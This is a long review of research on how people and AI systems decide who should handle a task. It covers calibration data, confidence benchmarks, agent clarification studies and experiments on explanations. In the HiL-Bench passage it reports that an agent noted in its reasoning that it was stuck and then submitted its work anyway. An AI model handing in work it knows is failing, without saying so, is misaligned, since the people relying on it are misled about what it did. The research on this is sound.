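Dreyfuss and Raux tested how such beliefs affect delegation in an experiment with 117 people. Each participant decided 60 times whether to give a problem to another person or to an AI, and learned each time whether the one they chose had got it right. People got 78% of the problems labelled blue right and 23% of those labelled green, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants never solved these problems themselves, so misjudging their own ability can't explain their choices.

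At the end, each participant decided who would handle ten more problems of each color. Giving the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI would yield about 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants chose the best division and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" instead, 73% chose the best division and 15% gave it everything.

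Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to projection. A participant who sees a human-like AI beat people at hard problems infers that it will also beat them at easy ones, as a cleverer person would. However, the groups were small and the researchers had picked success rates that made this mistake likely, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is elsewhere. The colored labels also grouped the questions for participants, which users of a language model have to do themselves.

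Projection can also make people give up on an AI that is mostly right. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot for parenting questions whose answers were mostly very useful. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood what the user wanted. These answers were all equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a stranger one. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen the stranger mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable ones.

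Other research suggests that people's ratings of an AI depend more on whether it makes a mistake than on how odd the mistake is. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone lowered its rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by only about 12 points more when a human would have spotted the person easily. People also project their preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a user, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

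People who expect AI systems to find the same things hard as humans do are partly right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues report in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024) that questions people find easy are generally easier for language models too. But they found no level of difficulty low enough for people to rely on the models completely. Human difficulty is some guide to how often a model will fail, but a user can't assume that the model will get an easy question right.

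### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

People's experience with an AI on one task may affect what they expect of it on another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tested this with 240 people. Each worked with the same AI on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions.

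For each item, participants either answered it themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. Because they chose before seeing the AI's answer, they were delegating in the strict sense, though the paper describes delegation as accepting the AI's output.

Participants carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Someone who rated its accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. A participant who had judged the AI's accuracy correctly on the earlier task would have started travel planning with an estimate about 18 points higher after the picture questions than after the grammar questions, although the travel plans were equally good either way.

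The paper treats any carryover as irrational. That standard seems too strict, because a user who knows only that a new system is good at one thing has some reason to expect it to be good at another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) has stronger evidence that people generalize too far. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

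In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, seeing one answer from an unnamed model usually had no effect on people's beliefs about an unrelated question. People in the belief-updating study saw ten answers from a system they were about to use again. The results may differ because people need several answers to form a general impression of an AI.

Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers calculated the ideal change from each participant's own statements about how much one right or wrong answer would affect her belief. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. One mistake should lower her estimate to 63%, but the typical participant would have lowered it only to about 66%. Because people learn this slowly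 and each task has only ten items, beliefs from the previous task can persist for much of the next one.

Delegation followed these beliefs only loosely. By the study's estimates, if someone had a 50% chance of delegating an item, a ten-point rise in her belief about the AI would raise that chance to about 55%, and a ten-point rise in her confidence in herself would lower it to about 46%. The 18-point difference in the travel example would raise it to about 59%. Spitzer and Holstein, by contrast, found that people's ratings of themselves mattered more than their ratings of the AI. Their participants received no feedback, so they had less reason to pay attention to the AI's performance.

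### Judging answers they have already seen

Even people who can read a language model's answer find it hard to tell whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Participants also generally overestimated how accurate the models were.

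In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Knowledge of the subject didn't seem to help either. In the tests with GPT-3.5, people who thought they knew a topic well had an average AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

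People were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, for example when an uncertain answer began with "I am not sure". Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to correct the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A person who correctly predicts that an AI will probably fail therefore gains nothing by doing the task herself unless she is likely to do better.

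Someone deciding whether to delegate has less information than these participants had, because she sees only the question. She might still predict better in some cases, since a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look right. Steyvers and colleagues did not test predictions made before seeing the model's answer. They also chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People's estimates might differ for a model that is usually correct.

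### Whether stronger models are easier to predict

As models improve, predictions about whether they will succeed become more accurate almost automatically. If a model gets 95% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be right 95% of the time without knowing which questions it will fail. Such predictions don't help people decide which questions to give the model and which to answer themselves.

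Suppose a user suspects half of the questions a model will get wrong and a fifth of those it will get right. Her AUC is 0.65, which is higher than Steyvers and colleagues' participants achieved when they could see the answers. The table shows what happens with 1,000 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets wrong | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong answers she suspects | 150 | 25 |
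| Right answers she suspects | 140 | 190 |
| Model's accuracy on the questions she suspects | 48% | 88% |

With the weaker model, a person should keep the questions she expects it to get wrong if she would get more than 48% of them right. With the stronger model, she would have to get more than 88% right, even though she is just as good at spotting its failures. Unless she is an expert, she should give the stronger model every question. For most everyday work, better models make delegation easier because predicting their failures matters less.

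Predicting which tasks a model will get right still matters when a single mistake could do serious harm, but better models may make this harder. A user who checks every answer will need about 200 answers to see ten mistakes if the model's error rate is 5%, compared with about 33 if it is 30%. With the more accurate model, she therefore has fewer chances to learn what kinds of questions it gets wrong.

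A model's failures are easier to predict when they have something in common. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' study could learn where an AI called Marvin failed because it always failed on the same kind of object. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right, and the 10% it gets wrong are the questions of one kind, which a user can recognize and would get right 80% of the time. If she answers those questions herself and delegates the rest, the two will score 98% together. If she instead delegated everything to a model that is right 95% of the time but fails unpredictably, the score would be 95%, so the less accurate model would be the better partner.

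Some evidence suggests that the failures of stronger models are hard to recognize. After publishing their paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed in ways that didn't match people's sense of what is difficult. In a press release from the Universitat Politècnica de València, Schellaert argues that users can't be expected to catch such errors because they rely on models too much and fail to recognize wrong results. But these anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen, and both named models date from 2024.

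With the newest models, users may also learn from answers that only appear to be wrong. Most of the apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol that Agarwal and colleagues checked came from wrong or ambiguous records.

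## Whether AI systems know their own limits well enough to delegate

People often cannot tell which questions a language model will get wrong. If the model's confidence were low on those questions, software could pass them to a person, and nobody would have to predict its mistakes. Most language models seem to fall between the Cologne classifier, whose scores were low for nearly all of its mistakes, and GPT-5-mini, which was about as confident when wrong as when right. Their confidence is usually too high, but it often predicts which answers are right better than chance would.

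### Where an AI's confidence comes from

A classifier's highest score serves as its confidence, as in the Cologne study. The scores can be misleading for unfamiliar kinds of pictures, though they still worked on the blurred photographs. They must add up to 1 even when the right answer isn't on the list, so a classifier trained only on dogs may give a fox a high score as a husky.

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter works much like a classifier's score. In longer answers, the probabilities also depend on wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "the French capital", which makes a right answer look doubtful. It may also give a false sentence high probability because each word follows predictably from the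 last. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) points out that typical users probably don't know how to find these probabilities.

Users can ask a model how confident it is, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. On 2,487 medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models such as GPT-4 consistently stated more than 80% confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

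Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This exposes guesses, which tend to change from one attempt to the next, but misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Ten answers also cost about ten times as much as one.

Engineers can also train a separate predictor, such as a small model that estimates from the main model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Like a deferral rule trained on past records, this predictor may fail on new kinds of questions. A second copy of the main model can check the answer without further training, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

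### When an AI reports 90% on nearly everything

The AI that got 80 of 100 items right in the example can also show how much a threshold rule loses when confidence barely varies. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of 80 easy items and 40% of 20 hard ones, and the person is right on 70% of each kind.

| Confidence the AI reports | Threshold | Items passed to the person | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
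| 90% on easy items, 40% on hard ones | 70% | 20 | 86 |
| 98% on easy items, 90% on hard ones | 70% | 0 | 80 |
| 98% on easy items, 90% on hard ones | 95% | 20 | 86 |
| 90% on all items except five hard ones | 70% | 5 | 81.5 |
| 90% on all items except five hard ones | 95% | 100 | 70 |

If a badly overconfident AI reports 98% confidence on easy items and 90% on hard ones, raising the confidence threshold still restores the full gain. If it instead reports 90% on 95 of the items, including the 15 hard ones, no threshold can separate the hard items from the rest of the 95. The designer can only let the AI keep all 95 or give every item to the person.

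Some real systems come close to this. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* tested four systems on 237 exam questions, and each rated its confidence at 8 or higher on 94% to 99% of them. GPT-4o got 71 questions wrong and rated its confidence at 8 or higher on 67 of those. If it had referred every answer it rated below 8 to a person, that person would have received only five questions, four of which GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o's high confidence was still significantly more common for right answers than for wrong ones (p = 0.03), so a statistically significant link between confidence and accuracy can be almost useless for deciding what to delegate.

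### Calibration and sensitivity in recent models

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that 20 models, including GPT-3, had some ability to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but much less than people. Newer models do better on some tests.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores models partly by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right and reports $a$ as its confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated on average but has no sensitivity, and its Brier score is $a(1-a)$. The last column of the table gives this figure for comparison.

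| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three models scored much better than they would have with constant confidence, so their confidence must have helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about as well by reporting 69% confidence every time, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by always reporting 55%. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

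If an AI keeps only the items it is surest about, the threshold rule depends on how reliable its highest confidence ratings are, which an average calibration error can hide. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same average calibration error, 0.12, on a set of proof tasks. At the highest level of confidence, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.2 would therefore be much safer to use with a strict threshold.

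In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.87, which is high for a language model. Confidence fell by about five points when the researchers left out information, but it did not fall significantly when they included conflicting information. A system that refers patients to a doctor when its confidence is below a threshold might therefore refer a patient with a missing test result but not one whose test results contradict each other.

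Results also vary by model and task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested flagship models on questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 84%. In a harder test, the models had to find the answers to 41 questions in a folder of financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, they got 68% to 81% right, and Sánchez writes that their stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. The set of questions was small, and an audit found that the automatic grading affected several of the study's conclusions.

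The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' confidence is generally a weak to moderate guide to which of their answers are right. It also reports that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its confidence a poorer guide.

Moderate sensitivity adds little to the combined score. Suppose the AI in the example has low confidence in half of its 20 wrong answers and a fifth of its 80 right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.65. It hands these 26 items to the person, who gets about 18 right. The AI would have got 16 right, so the combined score rises only from 80 to about 82.

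### Forecasting success before a long task

A forecast of whether an agent will succeed is most useful before the work starts, because a failed attempt wastes time. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and tested separately whether they could. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

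Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could use such forecasts to make decisions. They offered each model nine programming jobs, one after another. The model could decline a job, but if it accepted, it earned a dollar for correct code or lost a dollar for incorrect code. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average.

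GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many jobs it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those offered. This raised its profit, although its forecasts had become no better at separating the jobs it could do from those it couldn't. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their forecasts of their own success, but those forecasts were too high. Fügener and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about people.

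*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks that required an agent to change several files in a real program. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUC before the work | AUC after the work |
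|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's forecasts of success before the work averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Seeing the finished code seemed to make all three models' forecasts slightly less informative, though chance could explain the differences. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code falsely reassures the reviewing agent. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it expected the exact name of a browser setting to be hard to find. The estimate made after seeing the code was 82%, but the code failed.

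Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally for working and broken code, so the forecasts became less overconfident but no better at telling the two apart. A statistical correction to the original estimates reduced the calibration error more, from 0.42 to 0.01. Anyone with records of past results can make this correction, but it doesn't change the AUC.

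Forecasts made during the work were not much better. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of the tasks, and it fell slightly more on tasks the model went on to solve. A company that called in a person whenever the agent's confidence dropped would interrupt a lot of successful work. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked, so a rule based on falling confidence might not work for other models.

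The same pattern appears with a newer model and much harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed 13 because they had already been solved or their statements were faulty. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

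The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could use such ratings to choose which problems to give the model first, but it would probably still fail on most of them. Nine successes are too few to measure the AUC precisely. The list also left out problems that the model rated below 50%, so the test can't show whether low forecasts are reliable.

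### People and models on the same tasks

An AI could still be the better delegator if people know even less about their own limits. Cash and colleagues compared people with chatbots available between 2023 and early 2025. When predicting American football games, people misjudged their own success rate by 16 percentage points on average, while ChatGPT misjudged its own by nine. In a game of guessing what a drawing showed, people's confidence separated right guesses from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Google's Gemini. After playing, people estimated their scores more accurately than before, while the chatbots' estimates got worse.

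On trivia questions with two possible answers, the AUC was 0.50 for people, 0.57 for ChatGPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.65 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbots' advantage may be weak evidence of better self-knowledge. People got only 52% of these questions right, about what guessing would get, and someone who is guessing can't tell which guesses are right.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that people and language models both tend to be overconfident, and that on the same task their confidence can be similarly good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It relies on an earlier version of Cash and colleagues' research, so it adds little independent support. Current evidence doesn't establish that language models generally know their own limits better than people do.

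### Asking because a request is unclear

AI agents mostly hand things back to people by asking questions, but only handing over the work counts as delegation. An agent may ask because it doesn't know what the user wants, even if it could easily do the work once told. If a manager asks for a report on "recent" sales, the agent could cover the last week or the last year, and a short reply would settle which. If the request is clear but the agent is likely to get the figures wrong, a reply won't help, and someone else should do the work.

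Much of the research on when agents should ask questions deals with unclear requests. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. An agent trained this way could become very good at asking what people want without getting better at recognizing work it can't do.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing details, making details ambiguous or adding contradictions. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without knowing how many seconds counted as quick. The agent could ask questions, and a language model standing in for a person answered those about one of the gaps. The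 table shows how many tasks three of the four models solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
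| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in tasks solved overstates how bad the agents were at asking, because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent that asks about each gap 61% of the time will fill all four gaps in a typical task only about one time in seven. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a fairer measure, and no model reached 50% on programming tasks.

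Like people, agents that decide for themselves whether to ask for help can notice a problem and still not ask. In 45% of one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for asking relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model got better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned a general ability to notice when it lacks information.

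*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that as agents asked more questions, their results often levelled off or got worse, while users had more work to do. *LHAW* (2026) concludes that current agents have no reliable way to ask only when the answer is worth interrupting the user.

### What agents ask in everyday use

The company Anthropic has published data on how often its programming agent, Claude Code, stops to consult people. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

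| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offering a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Requesting missing passwords or access | 12% |
| Getting approval before acting | 11% |

None of these reasons is that the agent expected to do the work badly. When it asks for a test result or a password, it hands the user a small step because it lacks access or information, not because the user is more skilled. The figures therefore show that agents often consult people, but give little evidence that agents hand over work people would do better.

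Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. However, complex tasks involve more choices and missing details, so even an agent with no such awareness might ask more. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it asks. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the data cover only one company's product.

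Some test systems let an agent hand a whole step to a person. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents on professional software, an agent unsure how to continue can ask a human expert to perform an action, then resume from the result. This is closer to delegation, although the agent may still be asking because it lacks information.

### Whether an AI can judge the person's chances

Even an AI whose confidence is perfectly accurate needs some idea of which items the person will get right.

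Suppose an AI correctly reports 90% confidence on 80 easy items and 40% on 20 hard ones. If a person averages 70% overall but gets only 35% of the hard items right, passing those items to her lowers the score from 80 to 79. A rule based on her average would make this mistake, because 70% is higher than the AI's 40%.

A deferral rule trained on the person's past answers can avoid this problem, but a language model talking to a new user has no past answers to learn from. It could look for signs of expertise in what the user writes, or assume that the same things are hard for both of them.

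Cash and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on that assumption. In the drawing game, words hard for ChatGPT were mostly hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.87 between their success rates. On the trivia questions, the correlations between people and the chatbots were only 0.05 to 0.21, which chance could explain. A chatbot that predicted people's difficulty from its own would therefore have done well in the game and badly on trivia.

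Even in the game, a strong correlation doesn't show who should handle the hard words, because people and ChatGPT could find the same words hard and people could still guess more of them correctly. Cash and colleagues also did not ask the chatbots to predict how people would do, so their results don't show whether a model could.

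## Whether people can learn to delegate better

People and AI systems both have trouble telling which items they will get wrong, but people might learn to do it better. Researchers have tried to correct people's beliefs about themselves and the AI, as well as the rules people use to choose what to delegate.

### Explaining the AI to professionals

*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which professionals made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. A randomly chosen half learned how the AI made its predictions in general. Nobody saw the AI's prediction for a case before deciding who would handle it, and nobody received feedback until the end.

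In the first experiment, 149 German real estate agents estimated the asking prices of four apartments in large cities. The agents and the AI used the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and year of construction. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real asking price. The ten agents with the most correct estimates each won €50.

The explanation was a set of charts, one for each fact, showing how the AI's estimate changed with that fact. For example, a very old or very new building raised the estimate, while one from the 1960s lowered it. The researchers drew the charts with SHAP, a common method that splits a prediction into each fact's contribution. All the agents also saw the AI's estimates for three example apartments, but not the real prices, so they could not tell how accurate the AI was.

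In the second experiment, in April 2025, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, leaving 152.

| | Agents, no explanation | Agents, explanation | Loans, no explanation | Loans, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Accuracy they expected from the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
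| Share of cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Combined result | average error of €335,426 | average error of €183,929 | 63.2% right | 66.0% right |

The explanations reduced overconfidence, increased delegation and improved the combined results, all by statistically significant amounts. They did not significantly change people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy.

The agents were badly overconfident. Without an explanation, they expected to get 54% of the prices right and got 11%, while with one they expected 44% and got 14%. The explanation seems to have lowered their confidence without making them better at pricing, since the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

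### Delegating more and choosing better

Agents who saw the explanation could have reduced their errors just by delegating more, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. If they had delegated 54% of the apartments, but their average errors on kept and delegated apartments had matched the other group's, the combined error would have fallen by about €45,000, less than a third of the actual improvement.

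The rest came from smaller errors on both the apartments that agents kept and those they delegated. On the apartments they kept, the average error was €289,856 with the explanation and €477,712 without it. On those they delegated, it was €91,992 with the explanation and €130,366 without it, though this difference was only marginally significant.

Each agent made one decision in four before seeing the apartment's description, and the researchers used these decisions to test whether agents had learned to price apartments from the charts. When agents chose blindly to keep an apartment, the explanation made no difference to their errors (p = 0.99). It helped only when they could read the description before deciding, which suggests they had become better at choosing which apartments to keep.

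In the same comparison, agents who got no explanation chose poorly. Their errors were about €139,000 larger on apartments they kept after reading the description than on those they kept blindly. Agents who got the explanation made errors about €35,000 smaller on the apartments they kept after reading the description. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting a tendency to keep the wrong apartments. But the €139,000 difference was only marginally significant, so chance may have made the group without an explanation look worse than it was.

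Measuring errors in euros also gives expensive apartments a lot of weight. A 10% error on a €2 million apartment counts as much as a 100% error on a €200,000 one. Agents who saw the explanation delegated many more of the apartments in Munich and Berlin, so a few expensive properties could account for much of the gain. Even with the explanation, the combined error of €183,929 was well above the AI's €113,524. Giving each apartment to whichever of the two, agent or AI, was more accurate would have reduced the combined error to €92,450.

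The loan experiment is easier to interpret because it counted right and wrong answers. In an earlier test, people working alone got 80.5% of the easier loans right and 46.2% of the harder ones. The harder loans made up 70% of the set, so their overall accuracy was about 56.5%. The AI got slightly under 70% right.

If the AI's accuracy was 69%, people without an explanation would have scored 63.2% by delegating the same number of loans at random, which is what they scored. People with the explanation would have scored 63.9% by delegating at random, but they scored 66.0%. By this rough estimate, about two of the 2.8 points they gained came from better choices. They would still have scored higher by delegating every loan.

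People in the second experiment also reported how confident they were about each loan. Without the explanation, their average confidence was 67.5% on the harder loans and 69.8% on the easier ones. With it, the averages were 61.0% and 66.2%. The explanation therefore widened the gap in confidence from about two points to five, but the gap in accuracy was 34 points. People's confidence became a better guide to which loans they should delegate, though still a poor one. They also became more underconfident about the easier loans.

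### Why disagreement with the AI helped

People usually cannot check their answers before deciding how confident to be. According to the theory behind *Knowing (Not) to Know*, they rely on signs such as how easily an answer comes to mind or whether something about it surprises them. An explanation that matches their own approach feels familiar and gives them no reason for doubt, while one that conflicts with it can make them wonder what they have missed.

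A loan officer might notice, for example, that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she has never considered important. She may start to doubt her judgment of new clients and delegate more of those cases to the AI. If she really is bad at judging them, her and the AI's combined results will improve.

After seeing the explanation, participants in the loan experiment rated how similar the AI's approach was to their own on a seven-point scale. Those who gave a 5 or lower became less confident, especially about the harder loans, while those who gave a 6 or 7 hardly changed their confidence. Most participants had been overconfident, so the drop brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

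The researchers did not control who disagreed with the AI, and people who noticed a difference may also have been more thoughtful or less sure of themselves. A rating of 5 is above the middle of the scale, so the group with "low" similarity included people who thought the AI's approach was fairly close to their own. A stronger test would randomly assign people to an AI that agreed or disagreed with them.

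Making people doubt themselves also helps only if the AI's judgment is good. If an AI had learned a false pattern, its charts could make people doubt sound judgments. In both experiments the AI performed better than the participants, so almost anything that reduced their confidence would probably have improved the results. With a weaker AI, the same loss of confidence could have made the results worse.

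The explanation also raised the agents' trust in the AI, so better self-knowledge was probably not the only reason they delegated more. The researchers estimate that trust accounted for 31% of the increase in delegation, but it did not explain why the agents chose better. They attribute about 38% of the fall in errors on the apartments agents didn't delegate to better calibration, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 21% to 133%.

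### Telling people they are overconfident

Telling people that they are overconfident is a more direct way to correct them. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, had 128 people predict 20 strangers' incomes. Participants received feedback on whether their answers were right and whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About 91% were overconfident, and one person was underconfident.

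In a second study, 159 people received similar training and then made 20 more predictions, either alone or with an AI's advice. Those who continued alone did not become more accurate, and their confidence did not match their accuracy any better. Those who received advice improved, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing too much with the AI, in both their answers and their confidence.

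This experiment was on advice, but the result for people working alone also matters for delegation, because the training did not help them judge their own chances of success.

One reason may be that telling people they are overconfident doesn't help them identify their mistakes. The charts in the apartment experiment gave agents something more specific to doubt, such as their prices for Munich.

Showing people the AI's confidence may make them worse at judging their own ability. Cau and Spano describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they returned to working alone. If a delegator's confidence reflects how sure the AI is, that confidence is a poorer guide to what she can do herself.

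### Showing people where the AI succeeds

People who can't improve their self-knowledge could still learn more about the AI. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024) tested this with the task from Spitzer and Holstein's 2026 paper, in which people could delegate any of 12 income predictions. Participants saw charts of how income varied, charts of the AI's accuracy for different kinds of people, both, or neither.

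Seeing the income charts alone raised the combined score by 1.7 points compared with seeing no charts, and seeing the AI charts alone raised it by 2.5, but both differences could be due to chance. Seeing both raised it by 7.2 points, a statistically significant gain equal to almost one more right answer out of 12. People who saw both also found the task more mentally demanding.

People may have improved by delegating more cases rather than by choosing better which ones to delegate. In a preliminary test, they got 57% of such cases right, about 20 points less than the AI, so delegating another 36% of the cases at random would have raised the score by the same 7.2 points. Seeing both kinds of chart also made people rate the AI about seven points higher without significantly changing how they rated themselves, which could have led them to delegate more.

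Spitzer and Holstein found no significant improvement from the charts in an experiment with the same design, the same number of participants and probably the same data. This is another reason to treat the 7.2 points with caution.

Taudien and colleagues also found that people's choices improved only when they saw both how certain the AI was and whether it had been right. Seeing both increased people's trust in the AI.

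This makes sense if people have to learn what the AI's certainty means. An AI that is 70% certain might be right 70% of the time or only 50%, and a user can't tell which until she has seen results. Results alone don't help her much either, because they don't show which of the next photographs the AI is likely to get wrong.

### Teaching people about AI in general

Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) taught people how AI models work and how their strengths and weaknesses compare with people's. According to *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior*, this training improved the combined results of people and AI. It also changed how people's view of their own suitability for a task affected whether they delegated it.

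People can use general training with many AI systems, but it can't teach a radiologist which X-rays a particular AI misreads. An AI may also be unusually good or bad at something for reasons that no general course would cover.

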